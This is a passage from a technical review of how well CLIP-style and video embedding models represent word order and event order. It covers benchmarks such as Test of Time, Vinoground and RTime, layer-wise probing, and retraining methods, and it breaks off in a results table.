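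The case is weaker on real photographs. LABCLIP raised CLIP's score on COCO Order from 48% to 81%, but a matrix can also learn to prefer well-formed captions. If all image vectors share a common part *m*, the score contains the term $m\cdot At$, which depends only on the caption. On SugarCrepe's swaps, LABCLIP raised the score from 62% to 74% when trained on COCO and to 68% when trained on CC3M, a set of web captions. SugarCrepe uses COCO photographs, so the 68% is probably the better estimate of what realignment itself achieves.

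*Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) encoded each object's description separately and matched attributes to single objects almost perfectly. Combining several objects into one query vector lost the structure needed for matching. This is consistent with the probe results, because a trained probe can detect information that an ordinary similarity score doesn't use.

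### Objects named first

A text encoder can also be sensitive to word order without representing what the order means. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP's text encoder is biased towards the object a caption mentions first, and its image encoder towards larger objects. They found these biases in several versions of CLIP and, after analysing the LAION training data, attributed them to how CLIP learns.

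*Analyzing CLIP's Performance Limitations in Multi-Object Scenarios* (2025) describes two ways to measure the bias in text. One is to train a classifier to detect each object from the text vectors, and compare its accuracy for objects mentioned first, second and so on. The other is to find the single-object caption whose vector is most similar to that of a caption with several objects, and count how often that caption is for the first-mentioned object.

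By this account, the vector for "apple, then banana" is somewhat closer to "apple" and the vector for the reversed sentence is closer to "banana", so the difference between them reflects emphasis rather than time. The order of mention can also differ from the order of events, as in "Before he eats, he watches TV", where eating is mentioned first but happens second.

This bias towards the first-named object could even make a discounted CLIP reward favour the right order in the two-button task, if the bias also raises the image-matching score of that button's picture. But "press the red button after the green one" names red first, so the reward would favour the wrong order for that instruction.

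### Newer encoders

Newer models can be even more sensitive to word position. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 on the first two sentences of detailed photo descriptions, with copies of "This is a photo." added in front. This only moved the useful text back, yet retrieval got worse in all four models, and performance dropped sharply in SigLIP and SigLIP 2 after just one or two added sentences.

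Swapping the two original sentences also lowered every model's performance, with SigLIP 2 losing the most, 8.5 percentage points. The first sentence of such descriptions is usually a summary, so the swap moves the most useful information later. Because the swap doesn't change the description's meaning, it should barely affect a good encoder.

Training on long captions did not remove the problem. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to long captions, lost 9.7 points when the first and fourth sentences were swapped. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) split captions into six segments, rearranged them, and also found that Long-CLIP strongly favours the beginning. The original first segment gave the best retrieval in every position, so both position and content matter.

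Lavoie and colleagues reduced the bias by dropping the summary sentence during training and sampling the remaining sentences without keeping their order. This makes sense for photographs but could be harmful for instructions. In "Put the apple on the tray. Put the banana on the tray.", sentence order may be the only sign of which action comes first, and this training encourages the encoder to ignore it.

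Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, measured how small changes to 190 search queries altered the ranking of about a million video frames. Reducing a query to its nouns or keywords changed the results considerably, and shuffling the remaining words changed them less. They interpret this as bag-of-words behaviour. This is a mild test because they shuffled only lists of nouns or keywords, which have little grammar, rather than full sentences.

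One of the tested models used Llama 3, a large language model, as its text encoder. It was among the most stable overall but did consistently poorly when queries lost their sentence structure. Even adding a full stop to a query changed the rankings that some models produced. A changed ranking after a word swap is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the new order.

### Word order and event order

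In a still-image test, a swapped caption has to describe a different picture, as with "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere". A model can distinguish these captions by tracking which colour belongs to which object, without representing "then", "before" or "after". It could therefore score 100% on SugarCrepe's swaps and still give "apple, then banana" and "banana, then apple" the same text vector.

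Adding the fruit instructions to the captions of such a test would not work either. A photograph of the finished tray fits both instructions. A photograph with only the apple on the tray favours the first, but does not show whether the banana followed. To make one caption right and the other wrong, the test needs a video, or at least a sequence of frames, that shows both placements.

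## Matching ordered videos to ordered captions

Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek (2023), in *Test of Time*, built a very simple video test of event order from coloured shapes.

### Coloured shapes

Each video shows a shape appearing, followed by the same shape in another colour, such as a red circle and then a yellow circle. Six colours give 30 ordered pairs, which three shapes and two temporal words, "before" and "after", expand to 180 videos with captions. The correct caption for this example is "A red circle appears before a yellow circle". The distractor swaps the events but keeps the temporal word: "A yellow circle appears before a red circle". A model has to give the correct caption a higher similarity to the video than the distractor, or pick the correct video for a caption, and chance is 50% in both tasks.

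Circles on a plain background look very different from the footage these models were trained on, so a low score might only mean that a model can't interpret the circles. As a control, Bagad and colleagues also tested the models on matching videos of a single event to their captions. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Model | Control, choosing the caption | Control, choosing the video | Order, choosing the caption | Order, choosing the video |
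|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP4Clip | 49.4 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 49.4 |
| CLIP2Video | 100.0 | 97.8 | 47.8 | 52.3 |
| CenterCLIP | 91.7 | 97.2 | 46.1 | 51.1 |
| VideoCLIP | 87.1 | 66.7 | 51.1 | 48.3 |
| Frozen in Time | 97.8 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| VindLU | 98.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| BridgeFormer | 100.0 | 97.2 | 51.1 | 42.2 |

Six of the seven models could usually match a single event to its caption, but none did clearly better than chance on order. CLIP4Clip failed the single-event control, so we can't learn much from its order scores. One score as low as BridgeFormer's 42.2% isn't surprising among fourteen results, since the sampling error for guesses on 180 items is almost four points.

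A model can score 50% without ignoring order entirely. A model that matches the first-named shape to the first one shown, ignoring the words "before" and "after", would get every "before" item right. It would get every "after" item wrong, because captions like "a yellow circle appears after a red circle" name the later shape first. It would average exactly 50% but still handle "apple, then banana" correctly.

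### Training on swapped clips

Bagad and colleagues then tried to teach event order to VideoCLIP, with a method they call TACT (Temporal Adaptation by Consistent Time-ordering). They join two clips from different moments of the same video, and join the clips' captions with "before" or "after". Swapping the clips reverses the order of events but not the direction of motion, because each clip still plays forwards.

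For a joined video $u$ with caption $t$, let $\tilde t$ be the caption with its events swapped. The loss for choosing the caption is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_u\cdot z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{z_u\cdot z_{t'}}+\alpha_1 e^{z_u\cdot z_{\tilde t}}+\alpha_2\sum_{t'\neq t}e^{z_u\cdot z_{\tilde t'}}}$$

where the $z$ are embeddings and $t'$ runs over the captions in the batch. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 1 adds the video's own caption in the wrong order as a hard negative, and setting $\alpha_2$ to 1 adds the swapped versions of the other captions. A mirror-image loss does the same with swapped videos. An optional further term, with weight β, treats the swapped video and the swapped caption as a correct pair.

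That optional term addresses a weakness of NegCLIP. With β = 1, each swapped caption is also the correct caption for some video, so the model can no longer lower its loss by rejecting that caption for every video.

Training took one to three hours on four consumer graphics cards. The table shows how often, in percent, the model gave a video's correct caption a higher similarity than the swapped one. The last column gives the trained models' results on the coloured shapes, where VideoCLIP had scored 51.1%.

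| Dataset | Average gap between the two clips | Before training | Joined clips, no swaps | Joined clips with swaps | Coloured shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | 6–7 s | 48.1 | 46.5 | 66.5 | 64.4 |
| ActivityNet | 58.8 s | 49.6 | 59.7 | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| Charades | 14.5 s | 47.1 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| Charades-Ego | 13.3 s | 53.7 | 60.1 | 68.2 | 85.6 |

An embedding model can therefore learn something about event order from fairly little training. Ordinary training on joined clips provided most of the gain on Charades but none on TEMPO, where the whole gain came from the swaps.

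The ActivityNet model is an outlier, with the best score on its own videos but a score close to chance on shapes. Bagad and colleagues attribute the high score to the long gap between its clips. After a minute, the people and the background have often changed, so the model can match each half of the video to its caption by recognizing the scene. It still has to connect the earlier scene with the earlier event, but it doesn't have to tell apart two actions in the same room. To test this, the researchers selected Charades-Ego clips with shorter and shorter gaps, keeping the training set at 10,000 clips. Accuracy fell as the gaps shrank, with a correlation of 0.92 between gap and accuracy.

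The loss settings suggest a second possible explanation. The best ActivityNet model used β = 0. With β = 1 and everything else unchanged, its accuracy on the validation videos fell from 86.3% to 63.8%. Bagad and colleagues think that ActivityNet already has enough different videos and that the extra pairs did harm. But the accuracy measure, like ARO, tests one video at a time, so a general preference for likelier captions can also raise it. If ActivityNet's captions contain hints about which event came earlier in the original footage, training with β = 0 would reward the model for using them, and β = 1 would largely remove that reward. This is speculative, but it would also explain why the skill didn't transfer to shapes.

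TACT worked poorly on base models other than VideoCLIP. On Charades, it brought Frozen in Time to 53.0%, VindLU to 54.1% and CLIP4Clip to 57.5%, compared with 77.0% for VideoCLIP. The number of input frames may explain the gap, since those three models take in 4, 8 and 12 frames respectively and VideoCLIP takes in 32, but the models differ in other ways too.

Among models trained on TEMPO, adding the $\alpha_1$ term also lowered accuracy on MSR-VTT, the standard benchmark on which order hardly matters. Models without the term ranked the correct video first for 14% to 15% of captions, compared with 9% to 13% for models with it. On AGQA, a set of questions about what happened before or after something else, adding the term raised accuracy from about 50%, which is chance, to about 57%.

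The trained models also did well on "First A, then B", a wording absent from their training, which suggests they learned more than a fixed response to "before" and "after". In a few informal trials, though, the TEMPO model got the order right for "before" but not for "after" or "first, then". The researchers suspect this is because about 60% of TEMPO's captions use "before".

### Reordered descriptions of long videos

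*VideoComp* (Kim, Piergiovanni and colleagues, 2025) tested longer sequences in unedited videos. It used datasets in which people had described each event in a video separately, and joined the descriptions into a paragraph in chronological order. Gemini 1.5 Pro then shuffled the sentences and added connecting words such as "then", but none that point backwards in time. In one example, a swimmer stands on a diving board, dives, hears the audience cheer and gets hugs. The shuffled version puts the dive before the standing and the hugs before the cheering.

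The model has to pick the correct one of two paragraphs for the video, so chance is 50%. On 280 such items from ActivityNet, four embedding models scored between 51% and 53%, within sampling error of chance. One of them was VideoPrism, a much newer model than those in *Test of Time*. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a generative model, scored 70%.

Kim and colleagues also trained their own embedding model on disrupted paragraphs. Their loss penalizes the model for scoring a disrupted paragraph above the correct one, or a heavily disrupted paragraph above a mildly disrupted one. This raised accuracy on reordering from 52.0% to 65.4%, compared with 60.0% for a NegCLIP-style loss on the same data. Adding an earlier training stage with videos made by joining four unrelated short clips raised it to 68.2%, almost level with Gemini. Ordinary retrieval became barely worse. On YouCook2, a set of cooking videos, the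 full method raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 58.2%.

As with NegCLIP's swapped captions, every shuffled paragraph is a wrong answer, so a model could learn to reject paragraphs whose events are in an implausible order, such as one in which the diver dives and is then standing on the board. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem for videos of procedures in general. A reader can tell without watching the video that baking an apple pie before washing the apples is wrong. Gemini's 70% may also come partly from such reasoning.

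### Natural pairs

Vinoground has a real video for each order of events. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write the captions. For each caption, a program retrieved the 20 most similar captions from VATEX, a collection of short videos with descriptions, and the researchers checked by hand whether any of the videos fitted. If none did, they searched YouTube. In one published example, one caption describes a toddler playing on the grass and then drinking from a water bottle, and the other describes the same events in reverse order. The two clips are seconds 5 to 15 and seconds 10 to 20 of the same video, so both show the same child and setting.

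Zhang and colleagues designed Vinoground partly in response to tests with joined or reversed clips, which they consider unnatural and too easy. They used ten joined-clip questions to screen the people who would take Vinoground, reasoning that an average person should get all ten right. In one of these clips, a man lifts weights in a gym and then a cat plays on the grass.

The table gives selected scores from 2024 in percent. Chance is 25% for the text and video scores. For the group score, it is 16.7% for embedding models and about 6% for generative ones.

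| | Text | Video | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.4 | 94.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 59.2 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.0 | 38.2 | 24.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 48.4 | 35.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.8 | 28.8 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.8 | 22.6 | 10.2 |
| VideoCLIP (embedding model) | 17.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| LanguageBind (embedding model) | 10.6 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| ImageBind (embedding model) | 9.4 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

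GPT-4o clearly used the videos, since its text score rose from 10% with no frames to 28% with one frame and 54% with 32. The score fell to 49% with 64 frames, perhaps because the extra frames mostly added clutter.

The embedding models' video scores are even worse than their text scores, most likely because one clip in each pair matches both captions better for reasons unrelated to order, such as a clearer view of the person. This is a problem for using the similarity as a reward, where the video score is the one that matters.

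Scene changes make the matching easier, as they do with ActivityNet. Many of the models did much better on pairs where the camera's view or the background changes than on pairs where a person handles an object in two ways. A robot putting two fruits on a tray is more like the harder, object-handling pairs.

Generative models have since scored much higher. On the benchmark's website, Zhang and colleagues report a group score of 56% for OpenAI's o3, more than twice GPT-4o's original result but still far below people's 90%. o3 dates from 2025 and is several generations old, so current models may well do better. In late 2026, Oyama and colleagues measured 3.8% for the embedding model Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, and 6.2% after retraining it. On the pairs that differ only in the order of actions, retraining barely changed the score, from 2.7% to 2.9%.

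Other recent scores are hard to compare with these because papers report different metrics, and the same percentage reflects very different performance on a text score than on a group score. *VideoSSR* (2025) reports only the text score, on the grounds that it separates models better. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) reports only the group score and samples 16 frames per video.

Natural pairs are scarce. Searching 9,000 videos and then YouTube produced only 500, whereas Bagad and colleagues made more than 155,000 joined clips from 2,679 Charades-Ego videos. Natural pairs can therefore serve as a test, but there is little choice except to train on joined clips. Videos of coloured shapes are as easy to make as joined clips, and their scenery doesn't reveal the order, but a model that passes a test with circles might still fail with hands and fruit.

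### Measuring how much a reordered caption changes

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, used these datasets to study something else, namely whether video encoders and text encoders that trained separately organize the same material in the same way. For each video, they find the *k* videos with the most similar embeddings. For its caption, they find the *k* captions with the most similar embeddings. Alignment is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

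$$A=\frac{1}{kN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{video}}(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{text}}(i)\,\right|$$

The method never compares a video with a caption directly. On ordinary short videos with one caption each, the best encoders reached a little over 0.2. With more frames and ten captions per video, some came close to 0.4.

To test order, Zhu, Han and colleagues took 512 videos from VideoComp and set *k* to 5. They replaced each caption with its shuffled version, found that version's nearest neighbours among the normal captions of the other videos, and recalculated the alignment. The alignment fell slightly. It fell most for the video encoders with the highest alignment, which the researchers take as a hint that these encoders may be learning some temporal structure.

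A drop like this shows that alignment is sensitive to caption order, but not that the encoders match the order of events correctly. Suppose the diving video and its caption share two of their five neighbours, for an alignment of 0.4. The shuffled caption begins with the hugs, so the text encoder now places it near a caption about a wedding, which pushes out one of the two shared neighbours. Alignment falls to 0.2, even though neither encoder has represented the hugs as coming last. A text encoder that gives extra weight to opening sentences would produce the same result, and the new connecting words might too. A paraphrase that keeps the original order would be a useful comparison, since it could cause a similar drop. Alignment could also fall furthest for the encoders that started with the highest scores.

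Showing that a model matches order correctly would require a minimal pair, with a second video that shows the events in the shuffled order. The small drop also doesn't prove that the encoders mostly ignore order. The other captions describe entirely different videos, so shuffling a caption could move its embedding quite far without changing its five nearest neighbours.

The coloured shapes are more revealing, because there the nearest neighbours differ mainly in order. Each caption has three close relatives. For "a red square appears after a yellow square", they are:

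- "a yellow square appears after a red square", which has the same words and the opposite meaning
- "a red square appears before a yellow square", which also has the opposite meaning
- "a yellow square appears before a red square", which has the same meaning

With *k* = 3, many pairs of encoders aligned almost perfectly because both lists contained the same three relatives. With *k* = 1 or 2, alignment differed widely between models. The language models tended to place each caption closest to the one with the same words and the opposite meaning. The true paraphrase was no closer than the remaining caption, which also has the opposite meaning. These distances come from fairly shallow layers, with each caption's word vectors averaged into one, so deeper layers of the same models may still distinguish the two orders.

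## Where order is lost inside embedding models, and what retraining recovers

A low score on a minimal pair doesn't show where the model went wrong. In a video embedder built on a language model, a vision encoder turns the frames into tokens, a language network combines them, and the final state of the last token becomes the embedding. Frame order could be lost at any of these stages, or it could reach the embedding in a form that the caption's embedding doesn't match. Oyama and colleagues looked for where order is lost in Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, whose language network has 36 layers, and then retrained the model to see how much they could recover.

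### Adding the reversed copy

The main test for embedding models is RTime, from *Reversed in Time* (Du, Liu and Jin, 2024). With GPT-4's help, the team listed 144 pairs of opposite actions, such as opening and closing a laptop. They added objects to the pairs, searched the internet for matching videos and reversed each video. Annotators then rejected clips that look much the same in both directions, and reversed copies that no one would take for real footage, such as garbage coming out of a bin. For the remaining pairs, they wrote one caption per direction, such as a doctor putting on a surgical hat and the doctor taking it off.

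When Oyama and colleagues searched only the 990 forward test clips, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B ranked the right clip first for 89.5% of captions. When they added the reversed copies, this fell to 55.5%. A model that found the right scene equally often and then guessed the direction would get about 45%. In a separate test with only a clip and its reversed copy to choose from, the model was right 62.8% of the time. Multiplying 89.5% by 62.8% gives 56.2%, so nearly all of the drop comes from confusing a clip with its own reversal.

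This is still better than older models did. Du and colleagues gave the two-way choice to eight models, including CLIP, without further training, and the models scored between 48.7% and 53.1% at choosing the video. Training one of them, UMT, with each clip and its reversed copy in the same batch brought its score to only 54.5%.

RTime mostly tests motion direction. Some of its clips contain two events, such as a couple embracing and then rubbing their hands together, but the reversed copy plays each event backwards as well as swapping their order.

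### Opposite captions, nearly identical clips

To find out which side of the comparison is at fault, Oyama and colleagues subtracted embeddings. Write $t_F$ and $t_R$ for the vectors of the forward and reversed captions, and $v_F$ and $v_R$ for those of the two clips. The differences are

$$\Delta_t=t_F-t_R,\qquad \Delta_v=v_F-v_R$$

Over the 990 pairs, the caption difference has an average length of 0.67 and the clip difference only 0.29. The cosine similarity of a clip and its reversed copy is 0.95. So the model separates "a hand pushes a cup" from "a hand pulls a cup" fairly well in text, but it hardly separates the corresponding videos.

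The two differences also point in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.089. This matters because the matching signal *d*, the amount by which correct combinations score above average, is a quarter of their dot product. The averages give a rough estimate:

$$d\approx\tfrac14\times0.29\times0.67\times0.089\approx0.004$$

If the differences were parallel, *d* would be about 0.05. CLIP has a similar problem with still images. Its image and text vectors both encode which colour belongs to which shape, but in directions that barely match.

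A signal of 0.004 is small but not zero, which fits the 62.8% on the two-way choice. In 32% of the pairs, each caption was more similar to its own clip than to the reversed one. This measure is the same as the video score, and chance is 25%.

### From frames to one vector

Some of the loss can happen before a language network is involved. In *Chirality in Action*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) collected pairs of opposite actions, such as folding and unfolding something or taking and putting down a laptop, from three existing video datasets. Unlike RTime's clips, these all play forwards. For each pair, they trained a linear classifier on frozen video vectors to identify which action a clip shows, with chance at 50%.

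Averaging 16 CLIP frame vectors gave 53.5% accuracy on actions from the Something-Something dataset. Placing the vectors end to end, which keeps their order, gave 71.6%. A vector 16 times as long gives a classifier more features to use regardless of order, but a large gain is also consistent with averaging discarding the order. For InternVideo2.5, a much larger video model, averaging outputs only within frames, and not across time, raised accuracy from 55.8% to 80.0%.

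A short vector can hold this information too. Bagad and Zisserman trained an adapter, LiFT, that approximates the path of a video's frame features by a straight line:

$$z_t=z_s+\frac{t}{T}\,z_d$$

Here $z_s$ is the starting point and $z_d$ the direction of change over the *T* frames. If a door closes instead of opening, $z_d$ changes sign. The two vectors together have 768 numbers and gave 86.6% accuracy. A straight line suits a door that swings open, but it would probably do little to distinguish the fruit videos, since both start with an empty tray and end with the same two fruits.

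Training on captions may remove information about time. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, trained classifiers on frozen vision encoders to detect whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards. On V-JEPA-H, an encoder trained on video alone, the classifier was right 88.8% of the time, about as often as people (89.2%). On InternVideo2, accuracy fell from 81.1% after the encoder's first training stage, which uses only visual data, to 49.5% after the second, which aligns the encoder with text by contrastive training. This drop was measured in only one model, but the second stage is the kind of training used to make embedding models.

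The encoders of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL also scored at chance (49.5% and 50.7%). These results are less informative, because the encoders process frames largely separately and much of the temporal processing happens in the language network. The classifier pools the encoders' tokens without regard to their order, so it could hardly have succeeded.

The connection between the encoder and the language network can also lose order. Han and colleagues fed the first-stage InternVideo2 features to a language model through different connectors, and trained the whole system to answer whether a clip ran forwards. With a Q-Former, which compresses the video into a fixed number of tokens, accuracy stayed near 50%. A simpler connector that kept the time steps separate reached 95.1%.

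### Layer by layer

Oyama and colleagues froze the model and trained a small retrieval head on each layer of its language network. On MSR-VTT, whose captions mostly describe what is visible, retrieval kept improving up to the output. On RTime with reversed copies, it peaked at 42.6% in layer 29 and fell to 38.6% at the output. The fall was larger on a test with 174 action descriptions from Something-Something, which leave objects unnamed (e.g. "pushing something"). There, retrieval dropped from 56.5% in layer 28 to 44.6% at the output.

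A retrieval head depends on the captions as well as the clips, so the researchers also trained linear probes on the video vectors alone. The table gives the probes' accuracies in percent.

| What the probe predicts | Chance | Best layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two opposite actions a clip shows | 50 | 84.8 (layer 25) | 77.6 |
| Which of a clip and its reversed copy runs forwards | 50 | 82.2 (layer 15) | 65.6 |
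| Which pair of actions a clip belongs to, in either direction | 6.25 | about 79 (layer 25) | 79.0 |

The third probe, a control, shows that information about the kind of action in a clip survives to the output. Information about the action's direction fades, but a probe still scores 77.6% on opposite actions from the final vector, so part of the poor retrieval must come from how that vector is aligned with the captions.

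The last experiment blocked attention between tokens of different frames, starting at a chosen layer. Blocking from layer 12 onwards lowered retrieval by 9.1 points on RTime with reversed copies, and by 10.6 on opposite actions from Something-Something. Blocking from layer 24 onwards changed each score by at most 0.5 points. The model therefore combines information across frames mostly between those layers. That information isn't only about time, since blocking from layer 12 also lowered the MSR-VTT score by 3.9 points.

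The results of the probe for forward and reversed clips fit less neatly. Its accuracy was already 75.1% in the first layer, and blocking from layer 12 left its accuracy at the output unchanged. The last token can still attend to every frame under the blocking, so it may pick up some order directly from the frames' positions. The peak was also less distinct in the second model, InternVL2-8B-RA.

Generative models show a similar rise and fall. Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, ran videos forwards and backwards through three of them and compared the last token's state *h* in each layer *l*:

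$$\hat\tau_l=\frac{\|h_l^{\text{forward}}-h_l^{\text{reversed}}\|}{\|h_l^{\text{forward}}\|}$$

The difference peaked in the middle-to-late layers and then shrank. Adding the peak difference back into the later layers made all three models more accurate on questions about time, which suggests that the shrinkage does some harm.

The peak also depended on the question. It was high for questions such as "Is the person moving downwards?" and much lower, on the same clips, for a question about whether the scene was indoors. An embedding model processes a clip without a specific question like these. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B gets the same general instruction for every video, to retrieve videos relevant to the user's query. That may be one reason its vector contains so little information about direction.

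### Training on text alone

*Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (Bagad and Zisserman, 2026) introduces TARA, which trains the language network only on sentences, although training on videos would be the obvious remedy if the video vectors are the weak side. The training set has 20,000 groups of three, each containing a sentence, another with a similar meaning, and a hard negative. In about 1,000 groups, the hard negative describes the opposite action. For example, one group has two slightly differently worded sentences about a mechanic closing a tool box and a hard negative in which the mechanic opens it.

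The loss has the same form as NegCLIP's, with sentences in place of images. Text can affect video embeddings because the same language network produces both.

The method worked well on Tarsier2, a generative model that had no training as an embedder. For retrieval of opposite actions, mean average precision (mAP) is high when the right clips rank above the wrong ones, and a random ranking scores about 50%. Tarsier2's mAP rose from 77.7% to 88.9% on Something-Something and from 67.4% to 81.1% on EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person cooking videos. On RTime's two-way choice of video, its accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.2%.

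Bagad and Zisserman attribute this mainly to a smaller "modality gap", the offset between the separate regions that video vectors and text vectors occupy in many models. The offset makes fine comparisons harder. Text training spread the vectors out and reduced the offset. They also prove that a low text-only loss guarantees a low text-to-video loss, assuming that a video's vector equals its caption's vector plus a constant offset and random noise.

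That assumption is doubtful for opposite actions. If it held, clips of two opposite actions would lie at least about as far apart as their captions, because the constant offset cancels when one clip's embedding is subtracted from the other's, and noise can only add to the average squared distance. In Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B the clips lie less than half as far apart as their captions, so the proof doesn't explain what happens to direction in that model.

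The method also helps less when the model is already a good embedder. When Bagad and Zisserman applied it to Qwen3-VL-Embedding, mAP on opposite actions from Something-Something rose only from 72.0% to 73.0%. The share of ordinary MSR-VTT captions that retrieved the right video in the top five fell from 79.8% to 70.2%. A lighter form of training largely avoided this loss but also removed the gain on opposite actions.

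Oyama and colleagues repeated the experiment with a rebuilt training set, since the original is not public. The retrained model was much better at telling a clip from its reversal, with accuracy on RTime's two-way choice rising from 62.8% to 75.1%. But it was worse at finding the right scene, and on six ordinary retrieval benchmarks, the average share of captions for which it ranked the right video first fell from 58.4% to 44.8%. Retrieval with the reversed copies in the gallery rose only from 55.5% to 57.2%.

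In a single run of the recipe with general sentences in place of the 1,000 groups about opposite actions, most of the gains in direction disappeared, while ordinary retrieval stayed low, at 47.3%. So the groups about opposite actions seem to have taught the model about direction, and the rest of the text training seems to have caused most of the drop in ordinary retrieval.

### The keep loss and the pair loss

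Training on videos also damages ordinary retrieval. Oyama and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B on about 24,000 clips, with reversed and shuffled copies as hard negatives. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The average on the six ordinary benchmarks fell from 58.4% to 54.7% with LoRA, and to 50.1% when they trained all the weights of the language network instead. LoRA training also changed which clips were embedded near each other. Only 65% of a typical clip's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same.

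Their remedy is a keep loss, which penalizes any movement away from the original embeddings. With $v$ and $t$ for the new vectors of a clip and a caption, and $v^0$ and $t^0$ for the old ones, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}=[1-\cos(v,v^0)]+[1-\cos(t,t^0)]$$

By itself this would favour leaving the model as it is. A second loss, the pair loss, acts on each clip and its reversed copy. It uses two margins,

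$$m_F=\cos(v_F,t_F)-\cos(v_R,t_F),\qquad m_R=\cos(v_R,t_R)-\cos(v_F,t_R)$$

which are both positive exactly when the pair passes the video score. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\tfrac12\left[\log\!\left(1+e^{-m_F/\tau}\right)+\log\!\left(1+e^{-m_R/\tau}\right)\right]$$

with τ = 0.05. If both margins are zero, the loss is 0.69, and if both are 0.1, it is 0.13. For unit-length vectors, the sum of the margins is $\Delta_v\cdot\Delta_t$, or four times the matching signal *d*, so the pair loss raises the quantity that was so small in the original model.

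The two losses conflict less than one might expect. The clip difference grew from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase that moving each clip by 0.08 in opposite directions could produce. The clips' new embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to their old ones.

The table compares the results in percent. The last two columns give mAP on opposite actions from datasets that supplied no training clips.

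| Training | Ordinary retrieval | RTime with reversed copies | RTime two-way choice | Charades | EPIC-Kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 55.5 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| TARA (text only) | 44.8 | 57.2 | 75.1 | 67.8 | 75.0 |
| Videos with hard negatives | 54.7 | 57.8 | 68.7 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| The same with keep loss | 58.4 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| The same with keep and pair loss | 58.4 | 63.2 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 75.3 |

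Both losses were needed to raise the RTime score from 55.5% to 63.2% without harming ordinary retrieval. On the two unseen datasets, the full method did about as well as plain training with hard negatives, so its main advantage there is that it preserves ordinary retrieval. The share of RTime pairs in which both captions scored their own clip higher rose from 32% to 50%. In the other half, a reward built on these similarities would still favour the wrong direction for at least one caption.

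Oyama and colleagues chose the weights of the two losses on the test benchmarks, which could inflate the results slightly. But all the nearby settings they tried also gave gains, and choosing on 450 held-out clips instead led to the same settings.

Across 28 variants of the model, ordinary retrieval performance had a correlation of 0.92 with how near the clips stayed to their old embeddings. How far the weights moved mattered much less. Averaging weights can also keep the embeddings near the old ones. Training with the pair loss but no keep loss, and then averaging the weights with the original model's, gave about the same results as the full method.

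Retraining still involves a trade-off between sensitivity to order and ordinary retrieval. Adding the keep loss to TARA's text training brought ordinary retrieval back up to 57.8% but lowered accuracy on RTime's two-way choice from 75.1% to 67.3%. The full method also made retrieval on Charades worse when the wrong clips showed other actions instead of the opposite one, with mAP falling from 29.8% to 24.7%. Most of the harm was to actions with the same verb and a different object, such as putting down a blanket and putting down a broom. For a robot that has to place an apple and then a banana, confusing the objects would be as bad as confusing the order.

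The results in the table come from LoRA on the middle layers only (12 to 23), a choice based on the layer measurements. Training only the last 12 layers did nearly as well on RTime (62.1% against 63.2%), though somewhat worse on Charades and EPIC-Kitchens. So training the layers that combine the frames helps, but training only the later layers can still recover much of the information about direction.

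### Reversing the test clips

A model could get better at telling opposite actions apart without using frame order, for example by learning that clips of closing drawers tend to show fuller drawers. To check this, Oyama and colleagues reversed the test clips and kept the captions. A reversed clip of someone opening a door usually looks like someone closing it, so reversal should lower a model's score if the model relies on frame order and leave it unchanged otherwise.

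They split the improvement on the original clips into a part *a* that doesn't depend on order and a part *b* that changes sign when the clip is reversed:

$$G_{\text{original}}=a+b,\qquad G_{\text{reversed}}=a-b$$

The share due to order is then

$$\frac{b}{a+b}=\frac{G_{\text{original}}-G_{\text{reversed}}}{2\,G_{\text{original}}}$$

For InternVL2-8B-RA, retraining raised mAP on Charades from 54.8% to 65.3% with the original clips and lowered it from 50.1% to 43.2% with the reversed clips. These changes of 10.5 and −6.9 points give an order share of 17.4/21, or 83%. For Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, the share was 77% on Charades and 78% on EPIC-Kitchens. Shuffling the frames removed almost all of the gain on both datasets, which also supports the conclusion that most of the gain depends on order.

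Under this test, only 29% of the method's largest gain depends on order. On the 174 action descriptions from Something-Something, the share of first-place hits rose from 22.4% to 51.9%, but it also rose on reversed clips, from 14.4% to 26.8%. The model had been trained with the same 174 descriptions as captions, so it could improve by learning what each action typically looks like.

### Swapping the events instead of reversing them

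All of these gains concern motion direction. Vinoground's action pairs change the order of the events, but each event still plays forwards. Oyama and colleagues tested their versions of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B on Vinoground without further training. The table gives the scores in percent, with the group score also split by type of pair.

| Training | Text (chance 25) | Video (chance 25) | Group (chance 16.7) | Group: action order | Group: object changes | Group: camera view |
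|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
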